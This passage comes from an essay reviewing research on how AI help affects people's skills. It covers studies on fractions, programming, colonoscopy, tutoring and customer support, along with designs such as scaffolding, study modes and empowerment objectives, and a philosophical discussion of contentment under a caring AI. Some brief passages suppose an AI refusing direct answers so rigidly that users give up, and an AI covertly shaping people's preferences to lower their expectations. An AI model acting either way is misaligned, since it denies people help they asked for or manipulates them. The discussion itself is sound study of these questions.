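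If AI harmed only the people who asked for answers, a rough correction turns the six-point gap between the full groups into a loss of about ten points for each of those people. They actually scored 12 points below the group without AI.

These adults had probably missed some practice, and they may also have been less willing to try. A quarter of an hour is too short for them to have forgotten fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They also think people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. People who lost a free helper without warning may also have seen little reason to work hard for the same pay.

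The AI in these experiments gave correct answers, so wrong answers can't explain the harm. A caring AI that is completely reliable could have the same effect.

### Never learning

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience, up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a set of Python tools for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had access to an AI that could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

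The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent nearly a third of their time writing questions to the AI.

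Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every participant's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, people left most of the writing or debugging to the AI, and their average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked the AI for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The highest scorers let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code. But there were only 26 AI users, so each average comes from a handful of people, and they chose their own approach.

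Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found less harm in a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They asked 124 adults to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone at the start and end. For 20 minutes in between, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI to show them where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request subtracted a tenth of a point in one group and nearly a fifth in the other.

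At the end, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The group with cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had help and 87 for the group with more expensive help. Cheap help therefore seems to have slowed people down without making them less accurate, and a modest price may have prevented the slowdown.

Wu and colleagues emphasize that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the three groups, because people who find puzzles difficult are probably more likely to ask. Among people of similar initial ability, the number of requests didn't predict how much they improved. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved slightly more, but they also chose to do so, so the difference may reflect who they were rather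 than how they worked.

Both studies tested people within minutes, when tiredness or annoyance at losing the AI could still have affected them. In a randomized trial by André Barcaui, which Fan describes, 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Tiredness or annoyance wouldn't last that long, so they had probably learned less. The large trial of AI tutoring in school mathematics also found that students did worse in a later exam if the AI had simply given them answers.

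Some people who don't learn a skill while using AI still lose nothing they had before. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Emma Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because consultants without technical training could do data science with it but not after it was gone. These consultants did useful work and ended up about where they had started. A defender of dependence could reasonably ask what harm the AI had done them. That question is harder to dismiss for the consultants than for programmers, who might have learned the new tools if they hadn't had AI.

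### Losing a skill

To study deskilling, researchers need people who already have a skill and begin to use it less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which concerned colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had started using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were part of a randomized trial in which the AI was on some days and off others. But the result that suggested deskilling came from a non-randomized comparison of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without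 AI in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients but only 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

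One result fits either explanation. In the months after AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier, when they worked without it. AI usually increases detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, and that AI made up for only part of the loss. If they are right, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing doctors who were using it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

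A longer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Most of the apparent improvement over the first phase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%.

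The Norwegian study had no group of doctors who never used AI. About 17 months passed, on average, between the less experienced doctors' first and last phases, so they might have improved more without AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results are still evidence against a large and lasting loss. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian results for unaided work are statistically compatible with a fall of at most 21% for the less experienced doctors and 24% for the others, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

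Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor used to seeing growths marked on the screen may look less carefully on a day without the marks, then recover after giving up the AI entirely. That would be reliance rather than dependence, since the doctors could still manage without the AI, but the adenomas they missed in the meantime could still harm patients.

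Another long study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found that doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because gains from three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

### Workers who kept what they learned

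The best evidence that AI can leave people more capable comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved by 30% or more. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the AI helped new agents work more like the best ones. Agents who followed its suggestions more often also learned faster, even when it was unavailable.

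These agents were doing their actual jobs over several months, so the result is more relevant to ordinary life than one from a 15-minute session of fraction problems. An agent who read a good suggested reply, decided whether to send it and saw how the customer reacted got a worked example dozens of times a day. But the company introduced the tool gradually rather than at random, and agents who followed its advice may already have been keener to learn. The AI also left agents in charge of the conversation, and they would have had nothing to learn from if it had answered the customers itself.

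*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and had to read several sources, work out what was wrong and reply with a solution. Some had an AI assistant, which greatly improved their replies. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details without AI.

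People who had used AI did no worse on these questions than people who hadn't. Among people with less education, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, though more educated people still outperformed them once the AI was gone. The questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so the result suggests that the AI users understood their own replies. It doesn't show that they could have solved a different problem alone. Among the AI users, only those who had both used it heavily and worked hard themselves did much better than the rest.

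Another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, measured learning over a longer time. Fan reports that 211 people took supervised tests without AI, and that earlier access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

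Pay may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Cruces and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both paid people for doing well without AI, and both found that the AI users were about as accurate as everyone else. Liu and colleagues paid the same for right answers, wrong answers and skipped problems, and found a drop. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks differed in many other ways. It would be easy to test by repeating the fraction experiment with a bonus for correct answers. If the drop disappeared, AI would seem to have reduced people's willingness to try rather than their ability. That might still matter, because a caring AI would leave people few reasons to try.

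### From minutes to decades

The long-term effect of using AI can't be estimated by multiplying the effect found in a short experiment. If every 15-minute session with AI lowered people's scores by six percentage points, someone who began at 77% would be unable to solve any fraction problems after little more than three hours. The effect must therefore level off or fade, but nobody knows how soon. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether it would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it larger.

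Missed learning is more likely than lost motivation to add up over time. A participant's annoyance may pass within hours, but a child who learns a little less in each lesson starts the next one further behind, and school consists of thousands of lessons. This is a reason to worry about children even though most of the experiments tested adults, who had learned to read and do arithmetic before they used AI. A short study of such adults can't show how someone who had always had a caring AI would turn out.

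Records from online learning cover longer periods. Fan describes a study in which Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily do for them. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they had retained and rose on unsupervised tests. This is consistent with students handing in AI's answers and learning less, but students and courses may also have changed in other ways over those years.

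Studies that follow the same people for long are rare and small. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff and students at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants solved most of the easier mathematics problems but only 48% of the most complex ones. The study had no comparison group and let people use ChatGPT on the problems, so it can't show whether their own abilities had changed. The models of sudden dependence require the rate at which unused skills decay, which nobody has measured in long-term AI users.

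Fan proposes asking AI users for permission to link their usage records to their scores on regular tests taken without AI. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the AI gave people answers, hints or comments on their own attempts. This could show which kinds of help weaken people's abilities and how quickly.

Such research will get harder as AI spreads. Every participant in the last of the German surveys used ChatGPT, and there may soon be hardly anyone who has never used AI to serve as a comparison. To find out how its help affects people, a caring AI would have to investigate early, while some of them still work without it.

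## How AI help can be designed to build skill

People who ask an AI for explanations usually do better afterwards than people who ask it for answers. They may have been more motivated to begin with, but the pattern suggests designers could protect people's skills by changing the kind of help AI gives. Teachers already have a method for giving help that learners can later do without.

### Scaffolding

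Psychologists call this method *scaffolding*. The teacher supports the learner's own attempt and withdraws the support as the learner improves. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of how a tutor helped young children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The idea fits an older theory by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought children learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

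A tutor who uses scaffolding starts by estimating what the learner can do, then gives the least help that lets the learner get further. Afterward, the tutor sets a similar task without help. If the learner succeeds, the tutor helps less the next time. The unaided task matters most for preventing dependence, because a learner can follow every hint and still be unable to do the task without them.

Suppose a pupil has to find the equation of the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. She asks an AI tutor for the answer, and it asks what she has tried. She hasn't tried anything, so it asks what she knows about the slopes of parallel lines. She remembers that they are equal and says the slope is 2. The tutor tells her only that the equation isn't yet in the form *y* = *mx* + *c*, where *m* is the slope. She rearranges it to *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3 and corrects the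 slope to 2/3. When the tutor asks what else she needs, she notices that she has a point on the line. She writes *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), which gives *y* = (2/3)*x* + 13/3.

The tutor then asks the student for the equation of the line through (1, 4) parallel to *x* + 2*y* − 6 = 0, without giving hints. If she finds *y* = −(1/2)*x* + 9/2, the tutor can wait longer before helping with the next problem. If she gets the slope wrong again, the tutor can go back over that step and let her do the rest.

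*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also describes a path on which the AI's support never ends and the learner gets better at directing the AI. Someone on that path could do excellent work and still need the AI for all of it.

### A trial with nearly 1,000 pupils

The first problem and its hints come from the instructions for a real tutor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested it at a Turkish high school and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). In each of four lessons, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and everyone then took an exam without notes or computers. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the lessons in more detail.

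During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others could also use an ordinary chatbot, and the rest could use the guided tutor, which had instructions never to give the full solution. The table shows average scores as a percentage of full marks, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
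| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school looking only at practice scores might have thought both tools were a great success.

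The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its errors don't seem to have carried over to the exam. Pupils did worse on practice problems where its reasoning was often wrong, but not clearly worse on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mostly copied answers without following the reasoning. The guided tutor also had correct solutions and a list of common pupil mistakes supplied by teachers, so we can't tell from the trial how much of its advantage came from withholding answers.

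The guided tutor avoided the harm, but the trial gives no evidence that it taught pupils anything extra. Although they more than doubled their practice scores, their exam results are statistically compatible with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%.

### Tutors that improved unaided results

In September, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) observed that guarded help had prevented losses but had not yet left people better off than having no AI. Two months later, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported a gain from a much larger trial in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They encouraged university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly chose which classes would introduce their tools immediately and which would wait a term. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied mathematics,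 data analysis and business.

The teachers built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most of these tools required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Students in these classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams without AI, enough to move an average student ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

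This is good evidence that AI can leave people more capable after a term. But the trial couldn't show which designs worked, and the teachers may have improved their courses in other ways while planning the tools. Many students in the waiting classes were presumably using chatbots on their own, so part of the gain may have come from replacing worse AI help.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) tested how well a tutor estimates what learners can do. In the trial, 770 high-school pupils in Taipei used the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. For half of them, the system estimated their skill from their conversations and code changes, then used that estimate to choose the difficulty of the next problem. The others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

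Pupils with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam. Beginners gained about 0.22, while experienced pupils gained almost nothing. Everyone had the AI tutor, so the result shows the benefit of choosing suitable problems, not of having AI. The Hechinger Report notes that the pupils had volunteered and many were highly motivated.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the education company Eedi, compared human tutors with an AI tutor whose messages human tutors checked before sending. Among 165 British pupils, those tutored by the supervised AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those tutored only by people.

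### Making people try first

Several of these tutors ask for an attempt before they help. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments in which randomly chosen users of an AI tool were steered towards doing more of the work themselves, through methods including hints, written advice and compulsory note-taking. In four of the six, these users did better on later tests than people who used the same tool freely. This shows that guidance can improve AI help, though guided help may still be worse than none.

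Designers can also make people wait for an AI's advice or decide for themselves before seeing it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had about 200 people choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide first or wait 30 seconds before seeing the advice. They followed bad advice less often than people who saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. The experiment measured how well people used AI, so it doesn't show that these designs made them more skilled.

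Users may give up on an AI that keeps asking questions. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a small study in which most users of a Socratic chatbot, which answers questions with questions, stopped engaging with it. People whose chatbot answered everything did better on an immediate test. A good tutor would notice that a learner had given up and offer more help, but a rule against giving answers prevents an AI from doing this.

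Another approach leaves people free to ask for answers but tells them how they have been using the AI. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* reports an experiment in which people who received this feedback asked for the answer less often and later did better without AI. This approach suits adults well because someone who is happy to let the AI do a task can ignore the feedback.

### Study modes

AI companies already offer some of these features. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*, the mode gives hints and may refuse a direct answer until the user shows some understanding. Google has a similar mode called Guided Learning, and Anthropic has Learning Mode.

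Researchers tried all three by hand for *TeachLM* (2025). The systems spent almost no time asking what a student already knew or wanted to learn, so they began teaching without a good estimate of the student's ability. OpenAI's version also gave away answers with little prompting. Newer models may do better, but *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet systematically tested such modes in live classrooms.

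A student can also switch study mode off. Furze (2025) asked in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* whether students would bother using it, and there seem to be no public figures on how many do. An OpenAI employee quoted in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT 'study mode' feature aims to encourage critical thinking* admitted that getting a long answer immediately might feel more efficient. OpenAI hopes that students will notice they are learning faster and come back.

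People seem more willing to choose the slower kind of help when they have a reason to learn. Contractor and Reyes gave American undergraduates an ordinary chatbot while they studied a new topic and wrote an essay. Among those who used it, 61% worked with the AI, 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. These students knew they would be tested and could win money for doing well. In the larger of Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, where pay didn't depend on performance, most people with AI mainly asked for answers.

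In the university trial, use was uneven even for tools that teachers had built for their own courses. One teacher told Li and colleagues that some students used the AI a lot and the rest used it once.

### Rewarding AI for what people can bring about

Some researchers want to change AI's training objective so that it doesn't need a special mode. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much the person's actions can affect what happens. The assistant makes it easier for the person to reach a goal instead of reaching it for them, and it doesn't need to know what the goal is.

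Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare this to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. Their assistant tries to maximize

E[ Σ *γ*^*t* *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ) ].

Here *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is what the person does, and *s*⁺ is the situation at a later time. The *mutual information*, *I*, measures how much knowing the person's action helps to predict that later situation. The formula adds this up over all steps, and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over everything that might happen.

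For example, a woman in a corridor tries one of two doors at random. If each door leads to a different room, her choice determines where she ends up, and *I* is 1 bit. If both doors are locked, *I* is 0. An assistant that unlocks the doors raises *I* from 0 to 1 bit, but one that carries her to a particular room whatever she does leaves it at 0, even if she wanted to go there. Similarly, the yoked dogs in the helplessness experiments had no empowerment over their shocks.

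Myers and colleagues tested their assistant with simulated people. In a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, the simulated person and the assistant together scored 91 points, compared with 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that tried to work out the person's goals. In a maze of movable blocks, Myers and colleagues' assistant also beat the method from *AvE* in all but the simplest version. But people don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues note that having a baby limits people's choice of holidays, and that an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

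In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They trained an assistant to write only the parts that another model could easily predict, and to stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. Of 18 people who tried it, 14 said they would enjoy using it more than an ordinary assistant. Simulated programmers solved, on average, nearly three times as many hard problems with it as with an assistant trained only to imitate code.

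### Power with the AI and skill without it

None of these experiments tested what people could do once they no longer had the assistant. Ellis and colleagues' assistant saves an experienced programmer from typing routine code, but a beginner may need to write that code many times to learn how it works.

The formula allows complete dependence because it counts asking as an action. If an AI could carry out any request, a man could get an orchard or a bridge by asking for one. His words would have an enormous effect on the future, so the formula would give him a very high score. But he might have no idea how to plant a tree, and if the AI failed, he could bring about almost nothing.

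A training objective could count both kinds of ability. Let *P* be how well a task goes with the AI, and *K*₁ be how well the person can later do a similar task alone. The AI could then try to maximize

*P* + *wK*₁,

where *w* is the importance of unaided skill. Suppose answers get a student 90 marks on tonight's homework and leave her able to score 50 alone, while hints get her 70 tonight and 65 alone. Answers are then worth 90 + 50*w* and hints are worth 70 + 65*w*, so the AI should give hints if *w* is more than about 1.3. The person could choose *w*, setting it at zero for a tax return and high for the cello.

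Measuring *K*₁ would be harder. People would have to do some tasks without help, or the AI would have to estimate their skill from how they worked, as the Taipei system did. An AI that aimed to raise test scores might also drill people for the test without teaching them much else.

Two projects have tried related objectives in simulated driving. One of them, *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses an AI coach that aims to improve how well the learner will eventually drive alone, while the learner tries to drive well now. After 40 minutes of training with this coach, lap times had fallen by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other kinds of coaching.

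*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested an assistant designed to keep drivers safe and improve their skill, in two studies with 60 learners. Learners' unaided driving improved up to seven times as much with this assistant as with ordinary shared control, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. This suggests that people don't always have to choose between safety now and skill later. But both studies were short and concerned skills that a computer can score easily, unlike writing a good letter or judging a friend's advice.

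### Why instant answers sell

Companies could use an objective like this, but they may not get better customer ratings for it. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who used the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial didn't think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. In the university trial, exam results rose but students' ratings of their courses didn't. A company that trained its AI on ratings would have had no reason to prefer the tools that taught students more.

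People can also prefer one kind of help while believing that another teaches them more. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared a Socratic chatbot with one that explained things directly, among teachers who wanted to improve their teaching. The teachers showed no overall preference, though they more often credited the Socratic chatbot with helping them learn. One complained, "I just want it to give me the solution". Only 39% preferred the version they thought had taught them more.

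Instant answers probably help a company's revenue too. Someone who learns to write her own reports may stop paying for help, and someone who finds the hints tiresome can switch to a rival's chatbot. A company would therefore lose some business by following any rules it sets itself about reliance. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team accepts that people can use the standard version as an "answer machine".

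User ratings don't always favour AI that does more for people. Most of the programmers in the study by Ellis and colleagues preferred the assistant that wrote less. A company could also ask for ratings a month later, after users had tried something similar alone. Schools and employers that buy AI for other people can insist on seeing what those people can do without it, and the Taipei course ended with an exam that allowed no devices. An adult using AI at home usually has nobody to set such an exam, and may have good reasons to want just the answer.

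## Whether contentment shows that dependence is good

If an AI offered to teach people to manage without it, most of them might say no. Suppose a caring AI has run a remote valley for sixty years. It grows the food, treats the sick, settles disputes and helps parents raise their children. Hardly anyone under fifty has ever cooked a meal or mended a roof. A visitor asks Ruth, who is thirty, whether she would like to learn. Ruth sings in a choir, swims every morning and has plenty of friends. She says she wants nothing else, and nearly everyone in the valley says the same.

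Ruth's answer is good evidence that she enjoys her life, which is all that matters to a hedonist. It is much weaker evidence that this is the best life she could have had, because people get used to many kinds of life, including very bad ones.

### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The social theorist Jon Elster used this fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians. If all that matters is whether wants are satisfied, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him.

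Elster called wants like the fox's *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to limited options. He thought people did this without realizing it. He contrasted it with character planning, in which people know what they can't have and deliberately learn to want something else. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might train herself to love conducting.

The line between adaptive and planned preferences is hard to draw exactly. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster sometimes writes as if adaptive preferences have causes and planned ones don't, but the pianist's new love of conducting has causes too. He also suggests that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, but so does hunger. His third suggestion is that planned preferences come from a person's wishes about what to want. Colburn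 responds with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife raised to be obedient. She hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't, but the hatred may be more truly her own than the wish.

Colburn proposes that the problem is *covert influence*, which works only while it stays hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience suddenly wants some. People who learn why must either find another reason to want it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were too high to reach.

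Ruth may differ from the fox. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's view that people adapt to escape the pain of wanting something they can't get, but Ruth never wanted to farm. She could also learn exactly how she came to like her life and still like it, just as someone can know that she likes rice for breakfast because she grew up eating it. By Colburn's standard, her preference would be suspect if the AI had used methods that had to stay secret, such as making every childhood lesson about farming slightly dull.

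### Satisfied people who were badly off

The economist Amartya Sen worried more about people who had never hoped for much. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) describes slaves, destitute people and "the tamed housewife", who may dare to desire very little. Getting the little they want doesn't mean they are doing well. Sen also separates being happy from valuing something, since a person can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it. He thinks what people would value on "serious and fearless reflection" matters more.

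The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, retells one of Sen's examples. In 1944, the year after a great famine in Bengal, researchers asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6% called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows tended to be worse fed and less healthy. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't think their conditions were unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

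These cases show that satisfied people can be badly off, but a doctor could have found what was wrong with the widows, whereas an examination of Ruth would find nothing. Sen measures a standard of living by what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, and Ruth is probably better nourished than a farmer who feeds himself. Nussbaum's approach gives a clearer reason for concern, because she thinks governments should ensure people have some control over their surroundings, whether or not they have learned to want it. By that standard, Ruth is deprived if she has no say in how the valley is run, but not simply because she can't cook.

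A rise in satisfaction can mislead too. Sen gives an example in which someone gets less pleasure than before but has more of what they prefer. In the valley, people could get more pleasure but have less of what they prefer. The table gives invented scores out of ten for how satisfied each generation would be with each way of life.

| Generation | Looking after themselves | Complete AI care |
|---|---|---|
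| Ruth's grandparents | 6 | 5 |
| Ruth's | 9 | 8 |

Ruth's grandparents looked after themselves and reported a satisfaction of 6, while Ruth's generation lives under AI care and reports 8. The score rose only because younger people are easier to please. Both generations would be more satisfied looking after themselves than under AI care, so the higher score doesn't show that the AI made life better. The visitor can't discover this by asking Ruth how satisfied she is, because nobody her age has lived without AI care.

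### What did they give up?

Nussbaum thinks Elster is too suspicious of adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds get over it, and are probably better off. She gave up her own wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who dream of playing professional basketball eventually give up too. These people differ from the malnourished women in the importance of what they learned to live without. Judging that importance requires an account of what people need for a good life.

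The philosopher Serene Khader accepts this and tries to use as little theory as possible. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her definition. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and people might give it up if they examined it and lived in better conditions. It doesn't have to be irrational or unconscious. Khader wants outsiders to work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing.

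A vague idea is enough when people lack food or are in danger from a violent husband, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth is missing something basic. Hurka would say that a life without difficult achievements is stunted, while Bentham would ask only whether she was enjoying herself. Khader also warns outsiders against mistaking an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one, and the visitor might be making that mistake.

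Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences which other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing. He would use the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad. On this view, the visitor needs a better objection than that Ruth likes what she is used to. But the view relies heavily on Ruth's ability to appraise her own life, which her upbringing also shaped.

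### Tocqueville's gentle power

In 1840 the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a whole nation in something like Ruth's position. *Democracy in America* describes a vast, mild and orderly government that provides for people's needs and manages their pleasures. It would resemble a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, he writes, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". It softens and guides their wills without breaking them, and covers society with small, complicated rules that even the most energetic people can't get past.

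Tocqueville objects that these people would use their own judgement less and less, not that they would be unhappy. He also doubts that people who had given up managing their own affairs could elect good rulers. If he is right, Ruth's contentment gives the visitor little evidence about whether the valley is well run, because she has had so little practice at judging that.

His government deliberately keeps people childish, which a caring AI would not want to do. But if the AI offered lessons and everyone declined them, the valley might end up in much the same state.

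### A dilemma about adaptation

If adapting to circumstances discredits a preference, then it discredits Ruth's contentment, but also almost everything else people want. The visitor likes the food he grew up with and the career that happened to be open to him. He may admire hard work because he comes from a society that needed a lot of it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a man who grew up poor in the Depression and later became wealthy. The man still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread, which made his family miserable. Brandt thought such exaggerated desires would weaken once a person understood where they came from. The visitor's liking for effort could be a similar leftover from harder times. But Nussbaum replies that nobody can call the man's thrift exaggerated without some view of how much thrift is reasonable, and the same is true of effort.

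If adaptation doesn't discredit a preference, though, any carer can earn approval by lowering people's expectations. Suppose a man wants ten things and has six of them. An AI could satisfy all his wants by giving him the other four, or by bringing him up not to care about them. The second method might be much easier, and he would report being equally satisfied either way.

One solution is to examine a preference shaped by adaptation rather than ignore it. The visitor could find out how Ruth came to want her life, whether she knows of any other, whether people from outside would choose it, and whether she still approves of it after careful thought.

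### Examining Ruth's answer

Elster suggested a simple way to rule out sour grapes. If someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped that want. Ruth would pass this test if the AI really would give her land, tools and a good teacher. If nobody in the valley could teach her and all the land was in use, her lack of interest would look more like the fox's. Still, a preference can arise innocently and be bad for the person who has it, as with the women in Andhra Pradesh, who hadn't been tricked but were malnourished.

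They did lack information. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that critics who use such cases against preference-based theories have misunderstood what a preference is. People can put up with dirty water without preferring it to clean water. On this view, Ruth may only need to learn what else she could have, and the visitor needn't correct her desires.

However, she cannot easily find out what competence is like. A film about farming would leave out most of the experience, and a month on a farm would mainly show her what it is like to be a beginner. Becoming good at farming would take years, during which she would also get used to a different life.

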